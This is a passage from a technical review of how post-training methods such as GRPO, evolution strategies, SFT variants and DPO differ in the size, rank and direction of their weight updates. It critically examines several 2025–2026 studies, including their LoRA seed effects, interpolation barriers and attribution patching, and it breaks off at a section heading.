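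Low-rank LoRA can still perform well. Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab reported in 2025 that rank-16 LoRA matched full training in reinforcement learning. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) could not fully reproduce this when training with GRPO without a preceding SFT stage. Performance collapsed abruptly at sufficiently high LoRA ranks, and larger batches alone did not prevent the collapse. The paper attributes the disagreement to a combination of batch size, learning-rate schedule and length of training, and does not propose a general limit on rank. Good results at low rank also don't show what rank a full update has, because different updates can solve the same task.

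### GRPO and evolution strategies

In April 2026, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared GRPO with evolution strategies, a method that trains a model without calculating gradients. At each step, the program makes $N$ copies of the model, adds different random noise $\epsilon_i$ to the weights of each copy, and measures the copies' rewards. It then moves the original weights towards the noise that scored well and away from the noise that scored badly:

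$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}Z_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $Z_i$ is the reward of copy $i$, normalized as in GRPO's advantage but across the altered copies of the model instead of across answers.

Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on four tasks with 200 examples each: Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target), mathematics, chemistry questions, and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage). Evolution strategies used 30 copies of the model per step. GRPO used eight answers per prompt, a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and no KL penalty. The table shows accuracy after training on each task separately.

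| Task | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategies, 100 steps | Evolution strategies, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| BoolQ | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

They then trained on the four tasks one after another, using 100 steps per task for evolution strategies, and measured the accumulated update. Near-zero entries are those that changed by at most 0.00001, the threshold Mukherjee and colleagues used for sparsity.

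| Measure | GRPO, after one task | GRPO, after four | Evolution strategies, after one | Evolution strategies, after four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of update | 1.00 | 1.84 | 87.28 | 173.00 |
| Stable rank | 60 | 103 | 1,100 | 1,078 |
| Near-zero entries | 88.0% | 87.7% | 3.8% | 2.1% |

GRPO and evolution strategies are the clearest case so far of two methods that perform similarly but produce updates of different size and rank. After training on Countdown, their accuracies differed by less than one point, but the update from evolution strategies was 87 times as long as GRPO's and had 18 times its stable rank. Their accuracies differed more on chemistry. Evolution strategies also used about 3.7 times as much computation at 100 steps.

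Random drift explains almost all of the difference in length. If the reward did not depend on the weights at all, evolution strategies would still move them, because the noise rarely cancels exactly. The expected squared length after $T$ steps in a model with $d$ weights is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_T-\theta_0\|^2=\frac{\alpha^2\,T\,d}{N}$$

With $\alpha=0.00075$, 100 steps, 4.02 billion weights and 30 copies, the formula gives a length of about 86.8, and the measured length was 87.28. After all four tasks, the formula gives 173.7, and the measured length was 173.00. The part of the update that improved the model is so small that it hardly affects the total length.

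Random drift also accounts for the high stable rank. A matrix of independent random numbers with 2,560 rows and 10,000 columns, roughly the shape of this model's MLP matrices, has a stable rank of about 1,130. GRPO's value of 60 is far lower, so "low-rank" is a fair description in this comparison. But 60 is also far above 1, and it means that the top direction contains only about one sixtieth of the update's squared size, which fits the spectrum that Ye and colleagues found.

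The two updates were almost orthogonal, with cosine similarities between 0.0001 and 0.00027. Two random updates to a model of this size would typically have a similarity of about 0.00001, so these two had a small component in common, perhaps the part that solves the tasks.

Hoy and colleagues also tested whether the two solutions connect by mixing the final models' weights in steps of a quarter, from one model to the other, and measuring accuracy at each step. On every task, the mixtures scored close to or above the straight line between the two models' scores. The midpoint is the simple average that Wu and colleagues used to merge models, but here averaging two nearly orthogonal updates did no visible damage. This supports the view that orthogonality doesn't determine whether models merge well.

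The suggested explanation is that the two solutions differ mainly along flat directions. GRPO moves little in these directions because they contribute nothing to its gradient, while evolution strategies drift along them. When the researchers moved the starting model along GRPO's update, accuracy rose after a very short distance and fell soon after passing the trained model. Along the evolution strategies update, accuracy rose slowly over a much longer distance.

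Drift along flat directions can be harmful. After training on all four tasks, the model trained with evolution strategies had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% on MMLU, while the GRPO model had risen to 78.3%. But on an instruction-following test, evolution strategies gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. Evolution strategies also produced much larger updates than GRPO in a repeat with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which used one seed. Both methods initially reached about 37% on Countdown, but after training on the other three tasks, the evolution strategies model scored 20.3% and the GRPO model scored 40.3%.

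The comparison shows that stable rank can distinguish training methods that exact rank probably would not. It does not show whether stable rank can distinguish GRPO from PPO or DPO, since all three follow gradients of log-probabilities and none adds random noise directly to the weights.

### Does group scoring limit the gradient to two directions?

A paper from June 2026 proposes that GRPO's scoring itself concentrates the gradient. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, leave out clipping and the KL penalty and write the gradient for one prompt as

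$$g=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat A_i\,S_i$$

where $S_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability of answer $i$. For a reward given only at the end, they prove that each answer contributes one vector multiplied by one number, and that a group's advantages sum to zero.

Mishra and colleagues conjecture that these properties lead to low rank because answers to the same prompt share much of their wording and so have similar gradients. They suggest that this clustering, together with the zero sum, leaves only about two important directions. To test this, they trained a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on GSM8K with groups of two, four and eight answers and three seeds. Every 50 steps, they stacked the answers' gradient contributions for selected layers into a matrix with one row per answer. The matrix's effective rank, by the formula given earlier, was about 2 for every group size.

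The zero sum doesn't explain this number, because multiplying independent vectors by nonzero numbers leaves them independent, whatever the numbers add up to. The paper's maximum rank of 2 for groups of two is consistent with this, but the paper lists maximum ranks of 3 and 7 for groups of four and eight, where the same reasoning gives 4 and 8. A simpler explanation is that GSM8K answers are either correct or wrong. If correct answers have similar gradients to one another, and wrong answers do too, the rows will point in about two directions. The result for groups of two adds little, since two rows can't have a rank above 2.

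Even if the conjecture is right, it describes the stack, which is a different matrix from the weight update. Each row of the stack is one answer's whole gradient for a layer, written as a long list of numbers. A single row can have a high rank when it is arranged back into the shape of the weight matrix. Ye and colleagues explain this by deriving one token's gradient for a matrix $W$ as $\delta x^{\top}$, where $x$ is the input to the matrix and $\delta$ describes how the token's probability responds to the matrix's output. This product has rank one, so an answer of 200 tokens can produce a gradient of rank up to 200. Training then adds up steps from many prompts, and Adam rescales each entry separately. The stack can therefore have an effective rank of 2 while the final update has a stable rank of 60.

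Ye and colleagues take the same formula as evidence that one direction dominates, but a sum of many rank-one matrices can have any rank, and the formula applies equally to SFT. Neither paper measured the gradients of PPO or DPO in this way. For DPO, the stack would have only two rows per preference pair, so its effective rank could not exceed 2. The measurement therefore doesn't show that GRPO gradients are more concentrated than DPO's.

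### Which parts of the model change most

Rank describes the update to a single matrix. To compare updates across the model, Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, measured the length of each matrix's update relative to the original matrix. They trained three models with 1.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters on school mathematics (GSM8K), science questions (ARC-Challenge) and programming (OpenCoder). Mathematics produced the largest relative changes in all three models. In the smallest, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, these changes extended across many layers and several types of matrix, while the 7-billion-parameter model changed more moderately. The changes from the other two tasks were more localized.

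The training settings explain some of this pattern. All runs used LoRA, but the programming runs had a rank of 8, half the learning rate of the others, and adapters only on the four attention matrices, so their MLP matrices could not change. The paper also reports that layer-normalization weights, which rescale the vectors between blocks, changed little, but no run had adapters on them. The mathematics and science runs had nearly the same settings, and both made two passes through their data. But GSM8K has more than six times as many training problems as ARC-Challenge, so the larger changes in the mathematics runs may reflect more training steps.

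Ghosh and colleagues used their measurements to choose which layers to train. In the programming run for the 4-billion-parameter model, training only the first two and last two layers raised its success rate on a set of introductory programming problems from 8.8% to 10.1%, while training all layers lowered it to 6.3%. Training four randomly chosen layers would show whether the measurements had identified the right layers or whether training fewer layers helps in general.

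Varying LoRA's rank across layers can also reduce accuracy. *When Gradient Importance Lies* (2026) gave higher ranks to layers with larger gradients in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which helps in SFT. With GRPO on GSM8K, accuracy was 4.5 points lower than with equal ranks, and the layers' importance was fairly even to begin with. The result comes from one seed and a test of only 200 problems, so the difference is nine answers.

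Training all of a model's weights gives a better view of where changes fall, because nothing restricts them. In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo-2-7B-Instruct this way with GRPO and, separately, with SFT, using the same school-level mathematics questions. Both methods changed the query and key matrices most, especially in the middle layers. This may mean that training mainly changes which tokens the model attends to. SFT made much larger updates overall and also changed the middle-layer MLPs more, which may explain why it hurt performance on factual knowledge tests more than GRPO did.

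Two experiments with SFT gave these interpretations little support. Training only the query and key matrices made the model worse at competition mathematics than it was before training. Freezing the middle-layer MLPs improved results on one difficult science test but led to poor results on several others. Training only the matrices that change most may therefore not be enough to learn the task.

This comparison doesn't show that the algorithm caused the difference in size, because the learning rates and training data also differed. Rajani and colleagues used a learning rate of about $10^{-6}$ for GRPO and $5\times10^{-5}$ for SFT, fifty times higher. When they raised GRPO's learning rate to bring the two closer, training became unstable and the model ended up worse than before. The SFT answers came from DeepSeek-R1, while the GRPO answers came from the model itself. The starting model had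 also already been through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

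## Six training losses on the same answers

Most comparisons of training methods, including the one by Rajani and colleagues, change both the algorithm and the training answers. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained one model with six offline losses on the same set of mathematical answers, then added two on-policy runs. This comes close to the test for a signature, but DPO still had a different learning rate and much less data than the other losses.

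### The shared setup

The starting model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a finished chat model with 36 layers. The problems came from DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 math problems with known solutions. A teacher model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote four answers per problem, and a program marked each one correct or wrong. Five of the losses used about 75,000 of these answers. DPO needs a correct and a wrong answer to the same problem, which left about 1,800 pairs.

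All runs used LoRA on the four attention matrices in each layer, 144 matrices in total, and left the MLPs frozen. LoRA's update to a matrix is $\Delta W=\tfrac{\alpha}{r}BA$, with rank $r=32$ and scaling constant $\alpha=64$. The matrix $B$ starts at zero and $A$ starts with random numbers. In the main comparison, all six losses used the same seed and therefore the same initial $A$.

The peak learning rate was $5\times10^{-6}$ for five of the losses and $5\times10^{-7}$ for DPO, which diverged at higher rates. Nikolich and colleagues compared the models after 1,000 training steps of 32 examples each. By then, training with the other five losses had used 32,000 answers, less than half of the data for those losses. If DPO's batches also held 32 pairs, DPO training had gone through its pairs about 18 times.

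### How the losses weight an answer

Each loss multiplies the log-probability gradient of an answer or token by a weight. The table gives the study's definition of each weight, where the reward $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Loss | Weight |
|---|---|
| SFT | 1 for every answer, including wrong ones |
| RFT (rejection sampling fine-tuning) | 1 for correct answers, 0 for wrong ones |
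| RIFT (Reward Informed Fine-Tuning) | $1-\lambda r_i$ |
| DFT (Dynamic Fine-Tuning) | the token's own probability |
| Offline GRPO | $r_i$ minus the group's mean reward, plus 0.1 |
| DPO | $+\beta\sigma(-h)$ for the preferred answer, $-\beta\sigma(-h)$ for the rejected one |

The RIFT formula is odd, because any positive $\lambda$ gives correct answers less weight than wrong ones. *RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the loss differently. A correct answer has a weight of 1, as in SFT, while a wrong one adds a penalty of 0.2 times its probability. The penalty's gradient is proportional to that probability, which is tiny for long answers. If a wrong answer has 1,000 tokens with a typical probability of 0.9 each, its probability is about $10^{-46}$, so it has practically no effect on training. RIFT then amounts to RFT, unless the software uses some average over tokens instead.

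DFT nearly eliminates the updates from very unlikely tokens. SFT raises a token's logit in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, and DFT multiplies this factor by $p$. For a token with probability 0.01, the factor falls from 0.99 to about 0.01. For one with probability 0.9, it falls only from 0.1 to 0.09. DFT's updates are therefore largest for tokens with probabilities near 0.5. Nikolich and colleagues describe DFT as giving less weight to confident tokens, but their own formula gives those tokens more weight. The formula matches *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which introduced DFT to reduce the influence of poorly predicted tokens.

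Offline GRPO applies group scoring to the teacher's answers. Each answer's weight is its reward minus the group's mean reward, plus 0.1. If three of four answers are correct, the mean is 0.75, so each correct answer gets a weight of $0.25+0.1=0.35$ and the wrong one gets $-0.75+0.1=-0.65$. The 0.1 comes from KRAFTON AI's *Continual Post-Training of LLMs via Offline GRPO for Mathematical Reasoning*, which adds it only when all answers in a group are correct. Without it, the model would learn nothing from such a group, even if it couldn't solve the problem itself. Nikolich and colleagues add it to every group, so if all four answers are wrong, each still gets a weight of 0.1 and becomes more likely.

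Adding the same constant everywhere is equivalent to adding a tenth of the SFT loss:

$$\sum_i(r_i-\bar r+0.1)\,\ell_i=\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)\,\ell_i+0.1\sum_i\ell_i$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the negative log-probability of answer $i$ and $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward. Ordinary GRPO has only the first sum, whose weights add up to zero. The second sum pushes the model towards whatever the teacher's answers have in common, such as their style. Some similarity between offline GRPO and SFT is therefore built into the loss.

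### How far the updates agree

Nikolich and colleagues compared the updates by cosine similarity and by angles. The angles compare only the directions in which an update can change a matrix's output. For each matrix, they took the ten strongest of these directions from each update, and each set of ten spans a ten-dimensional space. The smallest angle is between the two most similar directions, one from each space, and the largest measures how far apart the spaces are where they differ most. The angles are medians over the 144 matrices.

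| Compared with SFT | Cosine similarity | Smallest angle | Largest angle | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | 0.977 | 6.7° | 36° | about 16 |
| RIFT | 0.967 | 8.2° | 40° | about 16 |
| Offline GRPO | about 0.74 | 18.5° | 76° | 14.8 |
| DFT | 0.572 | 26.7° | 85° | about 16 |
| DPO | about 0.06 | 54.6° | 90° | 24.5 |

SFT's effective rank was about 16, half the maximum that LoRA allowed. Its update was 2.84 long, close to RFT's 2.82 and RIFT's 3.04, while DPO's was one-thirteenth as long. DPO thus made a smaller change than SFT but spread it over more directions. The two updates partly share at least one output direction, although the paper suggests that they are orthogonal. The angle between them was 54.6 degrees, whereas two random ten-dimensional spaces would be about 80 degrees apart even at their closest.

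The near-identical results of SFT, RFT and RIFT may be due to the data as much as the losses. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves that weighted SFT trains the model to give each answer with a probability proportional to the teacher's probability times the answer's weight. If a teacher gives two correct answers with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4 and a wrong one with probability 0.1, SFT trains the model towards these same probabilities, while RFT trains it towards 0.56, 0.44 and 0. If all the teacher's answers are correct, SFT and RFT train the model towards the same probabilities.

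Nikolich and colleagues don't report how many answers were correct, but wrong answers may have been rare in this experiment. The 75,000 answers correspond to about 19,000 problems, and if each DPO pair came from a different problem, only about a tenth of the problems had both correct and wrong answers. A weaker teacher would produce more wrong answers, which could make SFT and RFT differ more.

They argue that RIFT and SFT take steps in the same direction, so if RIFT outperforms SFT, the reason must be the size of its steps. The original experiments by Liu and colleagues are consistent with this. On seven mathematical tests, RIFT averaged between 1.4 and 11.4 points higher than RFT across models and datasets. The team trained RFT at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and RIFT at $2\times10^{-6}$, so the lower rate may account for some of the advantage.

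A loss can change the direction of the update considerably without any information about which answers are correct. DFT's update has a cosine similarity of only 0.57 with SFT's. SFT pushes hardest on tokens to which the model gives a low probability, probably including many where the teacher writes differently from the model, and DFT removes most of these pushes. The two trained models were still about equally accurate.

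For offline GRPO, the paper also reports how much of the update is orthogonal to SFT's. This adds little, because the orthogonal share of an update's length follows from the cosine similarity $c$:

$$\frac{\|\Delta W_\perp\|}{\|\Delta W\|}=\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

With $c=0.74$, the orthogonal share of the update's length is 0.67. By squared length, 45% of the update is orthogonal to SFT's and 55% lies along it. The orthogonal share of the length grows with depth, reaching 0.79 to 0.86 in the last five layers.

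### Offline and online GRPO

The most informative comparison is between offline GRPO and online GRPO, in which the policy generates its own answers. Nikolich and colleagues ran online GRPO for 600 steps with the same LoRA setup, eight answers per problem and the same kind of correctness check. Its update had a cosine similarity of 0.025 with SFT's, compared with about 0.74 for offline GRPO. Both versions score answers relative to their group, so this scoring alone can't explain why the online update differs so much from SFT's. Nikolich and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling from the policy.

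This fits the earlier finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that on-policy sampling, not the use of wrong answers, reduced forgetting. It also fits the finding by Qi and colleagues that public SFT and reinforcement learning checkpoints were nearly orthogonal, although those models also differed in their data.

The conclusion is plausible, but the two GRPO runs differ in more than when the answers were written. A different model wrote the offline answers, so offline training also teaches the policy to write like that model. Offline GRPO's extra SFT term, which online GRPO lacks, reinforces this. Removing the 0.1 SFT term would show how much of offline GRPO's similarity to SFT comes from it. Training offline GRPO on stored answers from the starting model would separate the effect of which model wrote the answers from the effect of continually generating new ones.

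The study also included online DAPO, whose update was nearly orthogonal to SFT's too. The cosine similarity between the online DAPO and online GRPO updates was −0.16. That is far larger in magnitude than two random updates of this size would give, so the two partly oppose each other, although the paper describes them as nearly orthogonal. On-policy updates therefore don't seem to share a direction that researchers could use to recognize them. To judge whether GRPO and DAPO differ by more than random variation between runs, researchers would also need the similarity between two GRPO runs with different seeds, which the paper doesn't report.

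The paper is inconsistent about online GRPO's learning rate. It gives $1\times10^{-6}$ in its description of the run and $10\times10^{-6}$ in its limitations. When it compares the lengths of the updates, 0.30 for online GRPO and 2.84 for SFT, it says the learning rates were the same, which would make online GRPO's $5\times10^{-6}$. On *Capability Vectors*, the page for the published LoRA weights, AlexWortega lists online GRPO runs at $5\times10^{-7}$, $5\times10^{-6}$ and $5\times10^{-5}$, but none at either value stated in the paper.

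This matters mainly for the lengths. In the study's SFT runs, a tenfold change in the learning rate changed the length about threefold, so a lower rate could explain part of the difference between 0.30 and 2.84. The learning rate probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) also found much larger updates after SFT than after reinforcement learning at the same learning rate.

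### What a different seed changes

The main comparison used one seed, so shared random numbers could have made the updates look more alike than the losses alone would. To check this, Nikolich and colleagues repeated the SFT and RFT runs with a second seed and at three learning rates. Changing the seed altered the update far more than switching between SFT and RFT did. With the same seed, the SFT and RFT updates had a cosine similarity of 0.996. Updates from the same loss with two different seeds had a similarity of only 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest.

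LoRA's random starting matrix explains this. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix. Because $B$ starts at zero, the first step changes only $B$, and with plain gradient descent the update is

$$\Delta W=-\eta\,G A^{\top}A$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate with LoRA's scaling factor included. The product $A^{\top}A$ keeps only the input directions that the random matrix $A$ happens to cover. In a matrix with 2,560 inputs, these are 32 directions out of 2,560. Two seeds cover almost entirely different directions, so even with the same gradient $G$, their first updates would have an expected cosine similarity of only about $32/2560$, or 0.0125. The directions in which the update changes the output come from $G$ and are largely the same for both seeds.

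The similarity rises during training because $A$ also learns, and it rises more at higher learning rates because $A$ moves further from its random start. At ordinary rates, $A$ may not move far. *Come Together, But Not Right Now* (2025) found that LoRA weights ended close to their starting values across five seeds and four learning rates.

Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, had already seen the same division of roles in RoBERTa, an older language model. When they trained on one task with five seeds, the learned $B$ matrices were similar but the $A$ matrices differed. The reverse happened when they trained on four tasks from the same random start. Most of what the model learned was therefore in $B$, which determines the output directions.

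Two orthogonal updates can even have the same effect. Suppose a matrix takes two input coordinates that are always equal, so every input has the form $(a,a)$. One update uses only the first coordinate and adds $a\,u$ to the output, where $u$ is an output direction. The other uses only the second coordinate and also adds $a\,u$. Their cosine similarity is zero, but the model behaves identically with either one. Real inputs contain a lot of such redundancy, which lets $B$ learn a similar function from different random combinations of inputs.

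### Why the output direction is a better measure

A low cosine similarity can therefore mean that two models learned different things, or only that they started from different random matrices. The strongest part of each update, $\sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top}$, separates these cases because it has one input direction, $v_1$, and one output direction, $u_1$. For two updates with only this part, the cosine similarity is the product of how well their output directions agree and how well their input directions agree:

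$$\cos\big(u_1v_1^{\top},\,u_1'v_1'^{\top}\big)=(u_1\cdot u_1')\,(v_1\cdot v_1')$$

The table applies this to the agreement that Nikolich and colleagues measured, averaged over the matrices and without regard to sign.

| Comparison | Output agreement | Input agreement | Product | Measured cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with two seeds | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| SFT and DPO with one seed | 0.11 | 0.66–0.70 | 0.07–0.08 | 0.06 |

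The overall similarity is almost the same in both rows, but for different reasons. The two SFT runs change the output in the same direction but respond to different inputs because they have different random starts. SFT and DPO share a random start and respond to fairly similar inputs, but they change the output in different directions. The product is close to the measured values, but it is only an approximation because the real updates have more than one direction.

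The output directions of DPO and SFT have a cosine similarity of only 0.11, compared with 0.99 for two SFT runs. The full cosine similarity does not show this difference, because by that measure DPO is no further from SFT than one SFT run is from another. Output directions were also similar among SFT, RFT and RIFT (0.97 to 0.98), less so between this group and offline GRPO (0.78 to 0.80), and least between this group and DFT (0.64 to 0.67). Random output directions would have a similarity of only about 0.01 to 0.03, so DPO still has a little in common with SFT.

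Even the low overall similarities are higher than chance. *Mostly Reading* (2026) calculates that random LoRA updates of rank 8 would have similarities within about 0.00002 of zero. Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, explain why separate runs on one model and task should agree more than that. The runs start with the same task gradient $g$. In a simplified setting where $g$ stays fixed, each update must have a component along $-g$, so the average similarity over many seeds is positive. The proof doesn't cover full training with Adam.

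### The effect of the learning rate

DPO's learning rate was a tenth of the others'. Nikolich and colleagues found that changing SFT's learning rate by a factor of ten changed the direction of its update as well as the length. The cosine similarity between the two runs' updates was about 0.55, so the direction changed about as much as it did when SFT was replaced with DFT. Scaling two updates to the same length therefore doesn't remove the effect of the learning rate.

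The rotation is still much smaller than the difference between SFT and DPO. If DPO responds to the learning rate as SFT does, the lower rate should leave the similarity far above 0.06. The paper doesn't report whether the learning rate also rotates the main output direction, which is the better measure of what a model has learned.

### Interpolation between trained models

Another way to compare two trained models is to mix their weights in varying proportions and measure the loss of each mixture. If the loss stays low throughout, researchers often say the models lie in the same basin, while a peak between them is called a barrier. For the two SFT seeds, the loss at the midpoint was only 0.004 higher, so the two runs reached compatible solutions even though their updates were nearly orthogonal.

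Nikolich and colleagues report a "sharp non-monotonic barrier" between RIFT and DPO, and quote losses of 3.82, 7.06 and 8.64. The losses rise steadily, ending at DPO's own loss, so they do not by themselves show a peak.

The first value, 3.82, also can't be RIFT's loss if the measurements are consistent, because the paper reports RIFT's loss as 2.25 when it interpolates between offline GRPO and RIFT. Since the paper places the barrier in the half of the path nearer DPO, 3.82 is probably the loss at the midpoint and 7.06 the loss three quarters of the way to DPO. A straight line from RIFT's 2.25 to DPO's 8.64 passes through 5.45 and 7.04 at these points, so the measured loss would be below the line at the midpoint and almost exactly on it at three quarters.

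Whether the values count as a barrier depends on the definition:

- *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) requires the loss to exceed that of the worse model. None of the quoted values do.
- *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) measures the rise above the straight line between the two models. If 3.82 were RIFT's loss and 7.06 the midpoint, the rise would be 0.83. In the more likely reading it is about 0.02.
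- *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) compares the highest error with the average of the two models' errors. *BUMP* (2026) applies this to models with about equal losses, which RIFT and DPO don't have.
- *What can linear interpolation of neural network loss landscapes tell us?* (2021) counts any steady increase in loss. The path from SFT to offline GRPO would then have a barrier too, because its loss rises from 2.06 to 4.93, but Nikolich and colleagues place these two models in one basin.

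The loss is also a poor measure of DPO's solution. It depends on the probability the model gives the correct final answer immediately after the question, without any reasoning first. The DPO model reasons at length before answering, so it gives a low probability to an immediate answer. Its correct solutions to competition problems had a median length of 5,100 characters, compared with 1,100 for SFT. DPO has the highest loss quoted in the paper, yet it solved more problems than the other offline models. Measuring accuracy along the path, as Hoy and colleagues did for GRPO and evolution strategies, would be a better test.

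### DPO keeps the starting model's accuracy

The abstract presents DPO as the most accurate method, with 93.5% on GSM8K and 30.0% on AIME26, a set of 30 competition problems. The other offline losses scored between 87.3% and 88.2% on GSM8K, with no statistically significant differences between them. A later table gives different figures for DPO and adds the starting model:

| Model | AIME26 problems solved, out of 30 | Accuracy on GSM8K |
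|---|---|---|
| Online GRPO | 6 | 93.7% |
| Starting model | 5 | 94.0% |
| Online DAPO | 5 | 93.3% |
| DPO | 4 | 94.2% |
| SFT | 2 | 87.6% |
| Offline GRPO | 2 | 87.3% |

DPO solved nine of the 30 AIME problems according to the abstract, but four according to the table, one fewer than the starting model. The models in the table are described as consistently trained, so the abstract may report an earlier set of runs. On GSM8K, the table's DPO model scored 0.2 points above the starting model, a difference of about three questions out of 1,319. In these results, DPO avoided the loss of accuracy that SFT and offline GRPO caused, but did not improve the model's mathematics.

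This makes the accuracy difference weaker evidence that DPO found a special solution, because a model that changes very little should keep most of its abilities. A lower learning rate might have helped SFT as well. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) reports moderate improvements in SFT models after lowering only the learning rate, from $2\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$ for one model and to $10^{-6}$ for another.

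The on-policy runs are stronger evidence of a difference between methods. AlexWortega reports that online GRPO and DAPO stayed between 91% and 94% on GSM8K with every seed and learning rate tested. The highest rate was $5\times10^{-5}$, ten times the rate at which SFT lost accuracy, so a low learning rate can't be the only reason on-policy training preserved the model's abilities.

### Which model's representations moved?

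The study also used CKA to measure the similarity between the models' hidden states on 100 GSM8K prompts. The similarity between SFT and RIFT was above 0.99 in every layer. Their similarity to offline GRPO fell to about 0.85 in the last layer. DPO's similarity to offline GRPO and to DFT started near 0.93 and fell to about 0.45 from layer 25 onward.

Nikolich and colleagues treat the drop as a special feature of DPO, but a low score between two models shows only that they differ, and the paper gives no scores against the starting model. DPO's update was very short, and its accuracy matched the starting model's, while the other offline models had lost several points. DPO's representations may therefore have stayed close to the original while the other models' moved away. This would fit Shenfeld and colleagues' finding of a larger change after SFT than after on-policy reinforcement learning.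 Comparing each of the six models with the original Qwen model would show which ones moved.

### Does DPO have a signature here?

DPO's output direction is the best candidate for a signature in this study. Its difference from SFT's is far larger than the effect of the seed. This may be because DPO's loss, unlike SFT's, cancels much of what the two teacher answers in a pair share, including the teacher's style.

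Nikolich and colleagues found the same difference when they repeated the offline comparison with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. SFT, RFT and RIFT again had similar updates in every layer, while offline GRPO, DFT and especially DPO diverged in deeper layers. CKA with DPO fell to about 0.62, a smaller drop than in Qwen. DPO again scored five to seven points higher on GSM8K, while scores on AIME26 were near zero. The interpolation between RIFT and DPO also looked similar, with a DPO loss of 8.96. This makes it less likely that the difference is peculiar to Qwen, but the differences in learning rate and data remain.

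The amount of data may matter more than the learning rate. DPO trained on about a fortieth as many rows, all from problems where the teacher gave both correct and wrong answers. These problems were probably harder than average for the teacher, and DPO may have gone through them many times. Sasaki and Sato found that a few pairs come to dominate DPO's update after several passes, so the update's main direction could partly reflect a small number of problems.

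The study also includes only one DPO run per model. DPO's effective rank of 24.5 out of a possible 32 suggests that several of its directions are almost equally strong. In that case, small changes in training could replace one top direction with another, so two DPO runs might agree much less than two SFT runs do. Running DPO with a second seed would test this.

Researchers could check the effect of the learning rate without new training. According to AlexWortega, the published weights include an SFT run with the same seed and learning rate ($5\times10^{-7}$) as DPO, so its output directions could be compared directly with DPO's. Testing the effect of the data would take a new SFT run on the preferred answers from DPO's 1,800 pairs, with the same number of steps.

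## Information flow after PPO, GRPO and DPO

Weights and hidden states can show how much a model has changed, but not whether information now takes a different route through it. In a 2026 ICLR paper, Zhang and colleagues at Tsinghua University estimated the strength of the connections between blocks in four pairs of models, each pair being a model of about 7 billion parameters before and after training on mathematical problems. They report that PPO and GRPO made the connections stronger and more varied, while DPO had weaker or inconsistent effects. The evidence on DPO comes from a single pair, in which one of the three measures changed in the same direction as after PPO and GRPO.

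### The model as a graph

Zhang and colleagues can treat the attention and MLP blocks as the nodes of a graph because each block receives the sum of all earlier outputs. An edge connects each block to every later one and represents what the earlier block contributes to the later block's input. A model with 32 layers has 64 blocks and 2,145 edges, including the edges from the embedding and to the final output.

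The direct way to measure an edge's importance is to subtract the sender's output from that one receiver's input and see how much the loss changes. This takes a separate forward pass for each edge. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports around 10,000 edges in GPT-2 Small when each attention head is a separate node.

Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of all edges at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced it, and Zhang and colleagues adapted it. Let $H$ be the receiver's input, $O$ the sender's output and $\mathcal L$ the loss. Removing the edge changes $H$ to $H-O$, and a first-order expansion gives

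$$\mathcal L(H-O)-\mathcal L(H)\approx-\langle\nabla_H\mathcal L,\;O\rangle$$

One forward pass supplies every $O$ and one backward pass supplies every gradient, so the cost doesn't grow with the number of edges.

Suppose a block's input is a single number $h$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-h})$, and two earlier blocks contributed 2 and 1, so $h=3$. The gradient at $h=3$ is −0.047, so the estimated effect of removing the larger contribution is $0.047\times2$, or about 0.095. Removing it leaves $h=1$ and raises the loss from 0.049 to 0.313, an increase of 0.26. The estimate is far too low because the loss is almost flat at 3 and gets steeper towards 1. Adding the second-order term raises the estimate to 0.185. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction of this kind.

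Errors of this size also occur in real models. When Syed and colleagues compared estimated and true effects in a small model that completes descriptions of Python functions, $R^2$ was only 0.27. Their version replaces the sender's output with its output on a slightly altered prompt. *Beyond Patching* notes that such prompts are hard to construct for problems that take many steps. Zhang and colleagues instead remove the output, which is often a larger change, so its effect is harder to estimate from a gradient.

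### A loss on the model's own words

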